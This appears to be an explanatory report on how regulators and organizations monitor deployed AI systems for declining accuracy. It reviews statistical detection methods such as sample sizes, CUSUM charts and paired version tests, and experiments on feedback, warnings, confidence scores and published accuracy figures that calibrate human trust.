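European, American and British regulators all address how AI performs after deployment, but a fall in accuracy rarely triggers an automatic duty to act.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including many for hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. A property insurer's claims sorter would probably not count as high-risk. The supplier must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy. The organization that uses the system must monitor it according to the supplier's instructions. The supplier must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

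A supplier that has reason to think the system no longer meets the requirements must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, a user must suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities. The Act sets no numerical threshold for either duty, but suppliers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, so users can compare their own results with a fixed figure.

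These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities have to bring theirs into line later. A private company's system could therefore remain exempt if its design stays the same, even if changes in its customers make it steadily worse.

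In 2011, long before the current AI boom, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on banks' use of statistical models. They told banks to have people independent of a model's developers review it, and to keep comparing its forecasts with what happened. If the results fell outside the range the bank had set as acceptable, the bank was supposed to adjust, rebuild or replace the model.

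The 2011 guidance also addressed two problems that recur in AI monitoring. When outcomes take years, as with long loans, banks were to use early warning measures over shorter periods. They were also to track how often staff overrode a model and how those decisions turned out. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, suggested that the model needed revision. Comparing overrides with outcomes is much more informative than just counting them.

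In April 2026, the supervisors replaced this guidance with a shorter version aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still covers monitoring, but the supervisors said they would not criticize a bank simply for failing to follow it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the supervisors consider new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not the chatbot that explains the decision to a customer, which falls under the bank's general duty to manage its risks.

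The FDA relies heavily on reports of harm to monitor medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions connected with a device, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. These rules work best when somebody can connect a particular injury to a particular device. If an AI system goes from missing 5% of tumours to missing 8%, each missed tumour may look like an ordinary error, and perhaps nobody will realize there is anything new to report.

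The FDA can require follow-up studies of particular devices, but it does not generally require manufacturers to measure an AI device's accuracy in routine use. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance and respond to a decline. That September, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a closer look. Many of the prediction tools that hospitals use never go through FDA review.

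British rules require developers to provide evidence that a medical device performs as intended throughout its life. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group that the UK medicines regulator convened. The group recommends judging drift by its speed, size, cause and effect on patients. It also warns that a drop in accuracy does not by itself show which kind of drift caused it. A manufacturer that retrains its model without identifying the kind of drift could fix the wrong problem.

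## Tests of statistical methods for detecting degradation

Requiring organizations to monitor an AI system achieves little unless they check enough outputs to notice when it becomes less reliable. Checking that many can take months or years if the system starts out right 95% of the time.

### How many outputs to check

Suppose the insurer knows from a large test at launch that its claims sorter is right 95% of the time, and wants to know whether reliability has since fallen to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If the fall has happened, it wants an 80% chance of noticing, which statisticians call 80% power. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the institute's statistics handbook, gives the number of checks needed:

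n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the error rate at launch and p₁ is the error rate that the insurer wants to detect. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With error rates of 5% and 10%, the result is

n = [(1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.300) / 0.05]² ≈ 150.

| Reliability falls from 95% to | Checks needed | Time at ten checks a week |
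|---|---|---|
| 85% | 44 | About a month |
| 90% | 150 | 15 weeks |
| 93% | 820 | 82 weeks |
| 94% | 3,120 | 6 years |

A small decline can cause more errors than a large one because it takes longer to detect. The insurer handles about 230 claims a week and needs 15 weeks to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%. In that time, the system misroutes about 170 more claims than it would have at 95%. A fall to 93% takes 82 weeks to detect, and the system misroutes about 380 more claims over that period.

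For small samples, the formula slightly underestimates the number of checks needed, because errors come in whole numbers. With 150 checks, the insurer could raise the alarm at 12 errors, with a 7.4% chance of a false alarm, or at 13, with a 3.9% chance but only 75% power. NIST gives a correction that adds 20 checks for a fall to 90% and 50 for a fall to 93%.

The formula also assumes that the insurer checks a random sample, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that the person checking knows the right answer. Hospitals often can't meet the last condition, since treatment can prevent the outcome a model predicted. The insurer must also know the starting figure. If the 95% came from a sample no larger than the new one, each sample would need about 340 claims to detect a fall to 90%.

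A slow decline also violates the assumption that reliability stays constant while the insurer collects its sample. If reliability fell evenly from 95% to 90% over the 15 weeks, the sample would average 92.5%, and the insurer would detect the decline only about a third of the time.

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. An insurer that ran ten such tests, each on new claims, would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if the system never changed.

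### Adding up evidence case by case

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart removes the need to choose a date for the test. It keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls slightly with each correct output, and it signals an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

The size of each step depends on how much better one explanation fits the result than the other. An error is twice as likely from a system that is wrong 10% of the time as from one that is wrong 5% of the time, so it adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. A correct output is slightly less likely from the worse system, so it adds the logarithm of 0.90/0.95, which is −0.054. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives the same rule:

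new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + step).

An error followed by ten correct outputs and another error raises the score from zero to 0.85. About 13 correct outputs cancel one error. The score rises on average when the error rate is above about 7.2%, and drifts back towards zero when the error rate is lower.

Because the score never drops below zero, good results can't build up credit against later errors, as they do in a full average.

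The insurer still has to choose the threshold. The table gives approximate averages for this chart, assuming a sudden fall to 90% when the score is zero.

| Alarm threshold | Checks between false alarms | Checks needed to detect a fall to 90% | At ten checks a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 360 | 64 | A false alarm every 36 weeks, detection in 6 weeks |
| 3 | 1,260 | 110 | A false alarm every 2.4 years, detection in 11 weeks |
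| 5 | 10,800 | 205 | A false alarm every 21 years, detection in 20 weeks |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 5 makes detection about three times slower but false alarms 30 times rarer. That tradeoff seems worthwhile unless each week of delay causes serious harm. The best choice also depends on the consequences of a false alarm, which might be an afternoon of extra checking or the suspension of a useful system.

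*SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes software that chooses a threshold by simulation. In its example, a hospital that performs one operation a day wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, and the program simulates 200 such hospitals to find the threshold. An insurer making ten checks a week would need a threshold of about 5 to meet the same requirement.

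A chart designed to detect one size of decline is poor at detecting others. With a threshold of 3, the insurer's chart would take about 320 checks on average to detect a fall to 93%. A false alarm would take only four times as long on average, so an alarm after a long quiet period would be weak evidence that a small decline had happened.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tested CUSUM charts on 4,028 births in 2005 at a hospital in Bristol. They monitored low Apgar scores, which indicate that a newborn is in poor condition. In earlier years, 0.44% of babies had low scores, and the chart was designed to detect a 50% rise in the odds. For first-time mothers, a chart with a threshold of 1.0 would, on average, give a false alarm every 1,730 births and detect a real rise after 710. With a threshold of 1.5, these figures would have been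 4,420 and 1,300. They chose 1.0 because they considered late detection more dangerous than false alarms.

Together, the charts for first-time and other mothers gave four alarms for a rise in low scores. With thresholds that low, one or two alarms would have been unsurprising over so many births even if the rate had not changed. The year's total of 27 low scores, about ten more than expected from the earlier rate, is better evidence of a real rise. Sibanda and Sibanda applied the charts after the fact, so they could not show that an alarm would have led the hospital to prevent any cases. They advise staff to respond to an alarm by first checking that the data are accurate.

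Other tests support using accumulated evidence. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* simulated a change in how often doctors ordered unnecessary bone scans. A chart that used each quarter's data separately took 23.0 quarters on average to detect the change. A CUSUM took 6.7, and a running average that gave more weight to recent results took 5.5. An insurer that checks each quarterly accuracy figure on its own is using the slowest of these methods.

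*KAISEN* (2026), which tests tools for auditing clinical risk models, shows that raising the threshold can also make a chart miss changes altogether. Doubling the threshold cut the number of runs with a false alarm from 11 to 3 out of 48, but the chart detected the change in 38 runs instead of 41. When it did detect the change, the average delay rose from 1.46 to 2.87 monitoring periods.

An organization may also want to ignore declines too small to matter. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test whose alarm is meant to sound only when the running error rate exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance. The method limits the chance that the alarm ever sounds without such a decline. The tolerance has to stay tied to the original rate, or the insurer would again be using the moving standard that let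 its accuracy slip a little each quarter.

### Comparing two versions on the same items

When a supplier updates a model, an organization can test the old and new versions on the same saved tasks. Comparing only the total scores discards most of the information from this test.

Suppose the old version of the claims sorter routes 950 of 1,000 saved claims correctly and the new one routes 935. If the two scores came from separate samples of claims, chance alone would produce a drop that large about 7.5% of the time. But both versions sorted the same claims, so the insurer can check which results changed. Suppose the new version gets 25 claims wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 10 of the old one's mistakes. If the versions were equally good, each of these 35 changes would be as likely to be a new error as a correction, and the chance of 25 or more new errors would be 0.8%.

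The statistician Quinn McNemar introduced this test in 1947, and Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it for language models in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*. The test leaves out items that both versions get right or both get wrong, because they can't show which version is better. This removes the variation that comes from some items being harder than others. In a typical case, with accuracy around 50% and one item in ten changing between right and wrong, treating the two versions' scores as separate samples overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. An organization that treated them this way would need about five times as many items to detect the same drop.

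The Amazon researchers tested models compressed to run faster and more cheaply. The smallest overall drop they highlight is 0.3 percentage points, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that answered 20,282 questions. About 4% of its answers changed between right and wrong. At that rate, a test of this size would detect a true 0.3-point drop about two-thirds of the time, so 0.3 points is near the limit of what it can detect. The researchers also flagged a model if any of three methods of combining the results detected a drop, so the false alarm rate can exceed 5%.

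The method also detected a much larger drop in one compressed model's accuracy, from 57% to 18%. The researchers concluded that a bug in the software running the model was probably responsible, because the same model did much better in another program.

Changed answers alone are weak evidence of a decline. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, or moved it to different hardware or software that should have made no difference, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Tiny rounding differences can cause such changes. In two compressed versions of the model, 8.7% and 9.0% of answers changed, but only the second version was measurably less accurate.

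Dropping questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong reduces the computation the test needs. In one set of 12,032 questions, leaving out nearly half still kept more than 85% of the changes. The shortened test is good for comparing versions but no longer gives a realistic accuracy figure.

### Fluent answers and falling accuracy

All these methods compare a system's outputs with correct answers. Checking is expensive, so organizations look for proxy signals that a computer can calculate from the system's inputs and outputs. User ratings are another cheap signal, though they can fall because users' standards have changed, even if the system's performance has not.

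One idea is that a failing language model will start to contradict itself or give erratic answers. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested this with 100-turn conversations. In each, a model had to track something that kept changing, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and answer a question every turn. A separate program calculated the right answers.

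GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20. Meanwhile, stability, which measures how similar the model's wording is when it answers the same question several times, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coherence, which measures whether consecutive steps of its reasoning contradict each other, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. Agreement among repeated answers fell more, from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy had already collapsed.

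A model with the wrong stock figure can reason from it consistently and reach the same wrong total every time, so an alarm triggered by falling stability would not have gone off. In a comparison where the model received a correct summary of the current figures instead of the whole conversation, it was still right about 65% of the time after turn 20.

Şenol also tried five standard drift detectors, including CUSUM, and none gave a reliable early warning across models. This was partly because accuracy began to fall at the start, so the detectors had no period before the decline to use as a reference. An organization that installs monitoring after a decline has begun faces the same problem.

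Giving the models correct summaries removed the early collapse, but the detectors still did poorly when the questions became harder at planned points. A CUSUM detector given the models' true accuracy caught 6 of 18 increases in difficulty for one model and 1 of 18 for another. An alarm based on coherence caught 11 for the first model and 16 for the second, but it also sounded in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations where difficulty stayed the same.

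Some of this failure came from the monitor's design, which did not allow an alarm before turn 40 even though some changes came at turn 34. A later version without this delay detected 13 to 15 of the 18 changes when it tracked true accuracy, but only 5 to 8 when it tracked coherence, so coherence mostly lacked the usable signal found in true accuracy.

Single conversations were also too short to reveal small declines. Şenol calculates the smallest drop in accuracy that can be detected from a given number of answers. With 20 answers from a model that starts at 80% accuracy, a single test can reliably detect only a drop of about 24 points. Pooling the same stretch from each of six conversations reduces this to 10 points, and pooling 18 reduces it to 5. A company with hundreds of similar conversations a day could therefore detect declines that no single user could, if it can find out which answers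 were right.

The experiment used models far weaker than the strongest available, and its tasks all had exact answers. A stronger model might not collapse on these tasks. But the measures failed because a system can be consistently wrong, and this is true regardless of the model's strength.

### Changes in what users ask

Another possible warning sign is a change in users' requests. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using requests sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained small language models on some of the requests and tested them on requests from later months, other groups of users or other places, in 192 combinations. Another AI model compared each answer with one from a model trained on data that matched the test requests.

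Requests changed more as the gap between training and testing grew, and the older models lost more often. Averaged over all the time gaps, they lost 44% of comparisons, won 37% and tied the rest. The paper describes its results across all three kinds of change as large performance drops, with an average loss of 73%. This means that models lost 73% of comparisons to better-matched rivals, not that their accuracy fell by 73%. An older model could answer as well as before and still lose to a rival with more suitable training, so the experiment is better evidence of what an organization might gain by retraining than of how much a model has declined.

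The amount of change was also a poor predictor of the size of the loss. On the paper's main measure of similarity, where 1 means the same mix of requests, the average was 0.54 across time and 0.61 across user groups. Although the user groups were slightly more alike, models trained on one group lost 88% of comparisons on another and won 2%. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because the rival in the time comparisons had also trained on earlier months, so the two models had more in common.

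A gradual change in the claims the insurer receives would be a reason to test the sorter again. A new group of customers might also be a reason, even if their claims look much like the old ones.

### Monitoring inputs and outputs

Medical imaging offers a clearer test because researchers can compare drift alarms with a model's measured performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 in an Ontario hospital system. A detector that compared both the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones detected the arrival of COVID-19 with some delay, but the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, hardly changed.

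An organization that treated the drift alarm as proof that the AUC had fallen would have been wrong. But a stable AUC did not rule out a problem, because the model looked for 14 findings from a list that predates COVID-19. The AUC therefore did not measure whether the model helped doctors recognize the new disease.

The detector's sensitivity varied in ways that Kore and colleagues could not fully explain. It detected the addition of 5% more patients aged 18 to 35, but did not detect added patients over 65 until the increase reached 30%. With samples of 4,000 images, it detected a 40% increase in the share of men, but with samples of 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A small clinic might need months to collect enough X-rays, so drift detection does not solve the sample-size problem, even though it needs no correct answers.

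In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) used an experiment to separate detectable changes from harmful ones. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as by blurring, rotating or darkening them, and gave the altered images to two models. They tested one monitor that used a summary of the features each model computes internally before making its predictions, and another that used only the models' outputs. The first raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the second in 52%.

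The researchers then changed the internal features in a way that mathematically could not affect any prediction. The first monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did. The first monitor correctly detected a change, but that change could not have harmed a patient through the model's predictions.

Whether outputs or internal features were the better signal depended on the kind of degradation. Shifts in the average predicted probability were the best guide to how much the accuracy of those probabilities had worsened, but internal features were a better guide to losses in the models' ability to rank patients. Both models fell below the researchers' own minimum standard on ordinary images, but two better models gave the same result when the researchers changed only features that could not affect predictions.

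*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch when testing monitors for a model used in wireless networks. A detector of changes in the inputs raised an alarm in 43% of periods under one harmless change, but in only 13% under one that badly degraded performance. A monitor that directly estimated the model's error raised an alarm in 82% of harmful periods and 9% of harmless ones.

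Averaging over five periods improved the error monitor to a 96% detection rate and an 8% alarm rate in harmless periods. It made the drift detectors worse, raising their alarm rates in harmless periods to 60% and 53%. More data makes a detector more sensitive to whatever it is designed to detect, so a detector designed to flag any change will also flag more changes that don't matter.

Some changes in the data even improve a model's accuracy. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a model that predicted income from 1994 US census data was 9.5 points more accurate on women than on men, the reference group. A drift alarm would have correctly flagged the change in the data but misled users about the model's performance.

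The opposite case, in which accuracy falls but the monitored data doesn't change, is worse because no monitor of this kind can detect it. After a rule change like the insurer's new policy on water-damage claims, the system's inputs, outputs and confidence scores stay the same, but some decisions that used to be correct are now wrong, and only someone who knows the new rule can find them.

### When a proxy signal is worth using

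According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), organizations use input drift as a proxy for performance because they get the correct answers late or not at all, even though drift is only weakly related to losses in performance. The usefulness of a proxy depends on the kind of failure the organization expects.

| Proxy signal | Helps when | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|
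| Missing or unusual inputs | A data feed breaks or a code changes | The system barely uses the affected information |
| Mix of incoming cases | New work makes old test results out of date | The new cases are just as easy, or easier |
| Mix of outputs | A fault changes what the system decides | The right answers change but the outputs don't |
| Confidence scores | The scores are well calibrated on current work | The system is confidently wrong |
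| Coherence and stability | Faults make answers erratic | The system repeats the same mistake |

Confidence scores can serve as a cheap warning because, as Guan and colleagues note, wrong answers tend to come with lower confidence.

Input monitoring can also correct a checking programme that has gone out of date. Suppose the insurer checks 90 ordinary claims and 10 flood claims each month because it once received claims in that proportion. The system is right on 96% of ordinary claims and 80% of flood claims, so its measured reliability is 94.4%. If floods later make up half of all claims, true reliability falls to 88%, but measured reliability stays at 94.4%. Counting incoming claims by type would reveal the problem without anyone having to check more decisions.

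Kore and colleagues recommend using drift alarms to decide when to pay for a new measurement of performance. The insurer could respond to an alarm by checking 150 random claims in one week instead of over 15 weeks. If 13 or more are wrong, it has good evidence of a decline and can send more claims to adjusters. If only seven or eight are wrong, as expected from a system that is still 95% reliable, it can keep using the system and record the alarm as a change in the claims. In either case, it should continue its ten random checks a week, because a change in the rules would not trigger the alarm.

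## Experiments on feedback that corrects trust

Once the insurer has good evidence that its claims sorter has got worse, its adjusters need to reject more of the sorter's wrong decisions without rejecting more of its right ones. Researchers have tested several signals that might help people do this, but some experiments measured only one of the two effects.

### Learning the right answer

The most obvious remedy is outcome feedback, which *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tests in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth,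 it always disagreed with the participant.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students did not.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Adopted its fifth answer, with feedback | Adopted its fifth answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

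The assistant's record made a difference only when participants received feedback. Even then, most people adopted the answer of an assistant they had just seen fail four times in a row. The researchers had made persuasion easy by choosing a fifth question that the participant felt unsure about. The assistant's fifth answer was also right for about half the participants, so the fall to 61% includes some people who rejected a correct answer.

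The third experiment measures overreliance more cleanly. Its 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. The assistant's fifth answer was wrong for every student and concerned the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among students who held full conversations with an assistant that was wrong every time, 21% of those who received feedback adopted the fifth answer, compared with 48% of those who did not.

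After four right answers, feedback had the opposite effect. The assistant's wrong fifth answer misled 67% of students who had received feedback and 38% of those who had not. With about 50 people in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Confirming that a system is right makes people easier to mislead when it later fails, so an organization needs to keep giving feedback. An insurer that gives its adjusters feedback during a trial period and then stops may leave them more likely to be misled if the system later declines than if it had given none.

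People can also notice errors without becoming more cautious. In the first conversation of the second experiment, students who disagreed with the assistant adopted its answer 88% of the time when it was right and 54% of the time when it was wrong. Yet students who got wrong answers in all of the first four conversations were no more cautious in the fifth. The researchers suggest that people may feel confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant is unreliable. An adjuster who overrules the sorter five times in a morning might similarly treat each case as a one-off.

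The feedback in all these experiments was immediate and complete, and the differences in reliability were extreme. If the insurer's sorter is wrong 15% of the time, an adjuster who learns the outcome of five claims has a 44% chance of seeing no errors. An adjuster who handles 20 claims a day and learns the outcome of one in 50 would wait more than two weeks for five outcomes. The insurer would do better to pool outcomes across its staff.

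Organizations can collect outcomes by having staff correct the system's errors, but this can distort the staff's view of the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people to review a simulated system that located objects in images. Participants who corrected the outlines around objects trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Every group thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed.

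In two further experiments, participants adjusted the list of words that best identified a text's topic, a choice that is partly a matter of opinion. Making corrections no longer lowered trust, and every group thought the system was improving, although it had not changed. The insurer should therefore calculate a trend from the corrections rather than ask the people who make them whether the system is getting worse.

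### Warnings triggered by behaviour

In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, a general warning at the start had little effect. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested warnings that appear only when a person seems to be relying on a system too much.

Their rule compares the system's reliability, R, with the person's own accuracy at the same task, M. A person relies on the system too much by using it when M is greater than R, and too little by doing the task alone when R is greater than M. The rule infers trust from the person's choice, without a questionnaire. In the experiment, a warning appeared when a participant relied on the system too much and had also done so in at least one of the previous two decisions.

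Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints. At each one, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time until a storm began after the sixth checkpoint, when its reliability fell to 50%. The analysis included 116 of the 194 participants, because the others had flown too far off the route to inspect enough checkpoints.

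One group received no warnings. The others saw a red triangle, heard a falling tone, saw a cartoon drone's face, or read the message "This choice might not be a good idea." The written message worked best. In the group that read it, the share of manual inspections rose from 17% before the storm to 63% during it. Without warnings, the share rose only from 15% to 22%, which could be due to chance. The other three warnings raised it to between 37% and 42%.

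During the storm, the group with the written message was right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for the group without warnings. The differences in accuracy between the five groups could be chance, although a separate measure of how well people told potholes from intact road did improve clearly. The gain is about what the change in behaviour should produce. Participants' own inspections were right 86% of the time in the storm, so the expected accuracy with 63% manual inspections is

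0.63 × 86% + 0.37 × 50% ≈ 73%,

and with 22% manual inspections it is about 58%.

Every participant also had a reliability indicator on the screen, which dropped when the storm began. People without warnings hardly responded to it, even though it gave them the information they needed. The indicator changed people's choices only after a message connected it to what they had just done.

The researchers controlled the drone's reliability, so their program could issue warnings when automatic inspection became the worse choice without having to detect the decline. The insurer would have to learn from its own checks when the sorter had become less accurate than its adjusters. It might also wait a long time for a warning. If the adjusters are right 90% of the time and the sorter's accuracy falls from 95% by one point a month, the rule would trigger no warnings for the first five months. The sorter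 would still be at least as accurate as the adjusters during that time, but managers could become several points too confident in it.

Okamura and Yamada tested their rule only for overreliance. A similar warning could alert people who are doing work that the system does better, but the experiment did not include one. Every warning in the experiment was justified, but in an office with a poor estimate of R, some warnings would be wrong and could lead staff to reject good outputs.

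### Confidence scores

A confidence score on each output could help people decide which outputs to check. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles alone, then reconsider each answer after seeing advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right on ten puzzles and was labeled as high, medium or low confidence.

On eight puzzles the confidence labels were helpful, with high confidence on right advice and low confidence on wrong advice. On seven they were misleading because they were reversed, and on five the label was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after helpful labels and by two points after misleading ones.

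Misleading labels increased both overreliance and underreliance, which the paper measures as ratios. When people started with a right answer and received wrong advice, the ratio of switching to keeping their answer rose from 0.14 to 0.46. When they started with a wrong answer and received right advice, the ratio of rejecting the advice to accepting it rose from 0.54 to 6.29.

The experiment had no group without labels, so it can't show how much confidence scores help overall. The researchers also called a label miscalibrated whenever it did not fit the individual answer, but even a well-calibrated system is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high. The results are better evidence that people follow these labels than of how much an organization would gain from a better-calibrated system.

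People seldom notice that an AI's confidence scores are misleading. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, each with 126 people, on identifying which of three American cities a photograph showed. The AI was right 70% of the time, while its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practised on ten photographs and then judged 30 more without feedback. In the first experiment, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognized that its scores were too high, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognized that its scores were too low.

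In the second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with misleading scores now recognized the problem. With the overconfident AI, the paper's measure of overreliance fell from 41% to 32%, but its measure of underreliance rose from 73% to 80%. Advice improved participants' accuracy by about eight points, compared with seven in the first experiment, a difference that could be due to chance. With the underconfident AI, the disclosure had no clear effect on overreliance or underreliance.

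Participants who learned that the scores were wrong also lost trust in the AI's answers, although the answers were as accurate as before. The comparison is between two separate experiments, so differences between the participants may explain some of the change. Still, a notice that scores are too high gives staff a reason to distrust the AI without telling them how much to distrust it. If outputs scored at 95% are right only 85% of the time, the insurer could display 85% instead, although neither experiment tested corrected scores.

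Scores can also become misleading as a system degrades. Suppose the insurer sends every claim scored below 80% to an adjuster. After the insurer's rule change on water damage, the sorter still approves many claims that should now go to an adjuster, and it gives them scores of 97%. The threshold catches none of these mistakes, and the high scores discourage anyone from checking them. Harder work can also make scores misleading. The language models that Michael and colleagues tested were most overconfident on the hardest version of their task.

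The insurer can test whether its scores are still accurate by checking a random sample of highly scored outputs. If 15 out of 100 outputs scored at 95% are wrong, the scores are probably out of date. But this requires the same checking that the scores were supposed to reduce.

### Published accuracy figures

An organization can tell its staff how often the system is right overall, instead of scoring each output. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* with 545 people, who read transcripts of a 1950s American television game show. In each transcript, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and participants tried to identify the honest one. After judging five transcripts alone, they saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and they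 told roughly half of the participants how accurate it was.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to its guess, accuracy hidden | Switched to its guess, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | No clear change |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | No clear change | No clear change |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

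When participants couldn't see the AI's accuracy, they assumed it was right about 60% of the time and relied on all three versions about equally. Disclosing the accuracy therefore reduced reliance on the two versions that were less accurate than participants expected, and had no clear effect on the one that matched their expectations.

Participants still sometimes relied on the AI too much. The AI correctly picked the honest contestant out of three only 20% of the time, so each of the other two had on average a 40% chance of being the honest one. Participants who knew this should never have switched to the AI's guess, but they did so on 14% of transcripts.

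Telling participants the AI's accuracy did not reduce underreliance. Participants with the best AI were right on 46% of transcripts when they knew its accuracy and 48% when they did not. They could have reached 60% by always following the AI.

These figures were exact and described the same transcripts participants were judging, whereas a supplier's launch figure describes older work and possibly an older version of the product. If people compare a published figure with what they expect, a launch figure of 95% could sustain their trust for months after the system has fallen to 85%. Staff who had begun to suspect a decline might dismiss their own experience.

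The insurer should therefore publish each figure's date, the kinds of claims it covers and the number of checks behind it. If the system is 95% accurate, a figure based on 200 random checks will usually be within about three points of the truth, while one based on 20 could easily be ten points off. The experiment compared accuracies 20 points apart, so staff may also not respond to a smaller fall, such as from 95% to 85%.

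### Systems that sometimes give no advice

Some AI systems abstain, or withhold an answer, in some cases, such as when they are likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how this affects people's willingness to accept the advice they do get. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised one group on every decision but gave the other group no advice on two decisions in the middle. Participants in that second group were told in the instructions that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial.

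Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance of that advice from 38% to 53%. Among the rest, acceptance was 73% without abstention and 68% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the session and 41% later. In the group where the AI sometimes abstained, acceptance went from 61% to 67%, and the experts reported less mental effort. The group with constant advice saw more disagreement because the AI sometimes recommended a different but equally good option, but further analysis found no sign that this explained the result.

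All the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting more of it meant less underreliance. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how abstention affects overreliance. If the advice had become worse, the experts' greater willingness to accept it could have led them to follow more wrong advice.

Wolczynski and colleagues also chose at random when the AI would abstain. A real system would probably use its own estimate of uncertainty, which can become outdated in the same way as a confidence score.

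### Seeded errors and reliance drills

In *Monitoring Human Dependence on AI Systems with Reliance Drills* (2024), Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose that organizations deliberately put mistakes into AI-generated advice to test whether staff recognize them. They use healthcare as an example and argue that such drills should become a standard way to manage risk, but they do not test whether the drills work.

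A drill measures overreliance directly, because the organization knows which outputs are wrong. It doesn't measure the system's reliability, but it can help to estimate it. Software engineers have used this method since the 1970s to estimate how many faults remain in a program:

estimated real errors = real errors found / share of seeded errors caught.

In the earlier example, staff found 10 errors one month and 9 in a later one, although the true number had risen from 20 to 60. Suppose the insurer had also seeded 20 errors each month. Staff who checked half the claims would have caught about 10 of the seeded errors, and the insurer could have estimated the real errors at 10 / 0.5 = 20. Staff who checked only 15% would have caught about three, for an estimate of 9 / 0.15 = 60. The insurer would have seen that staff were checking less and that errors had risen.

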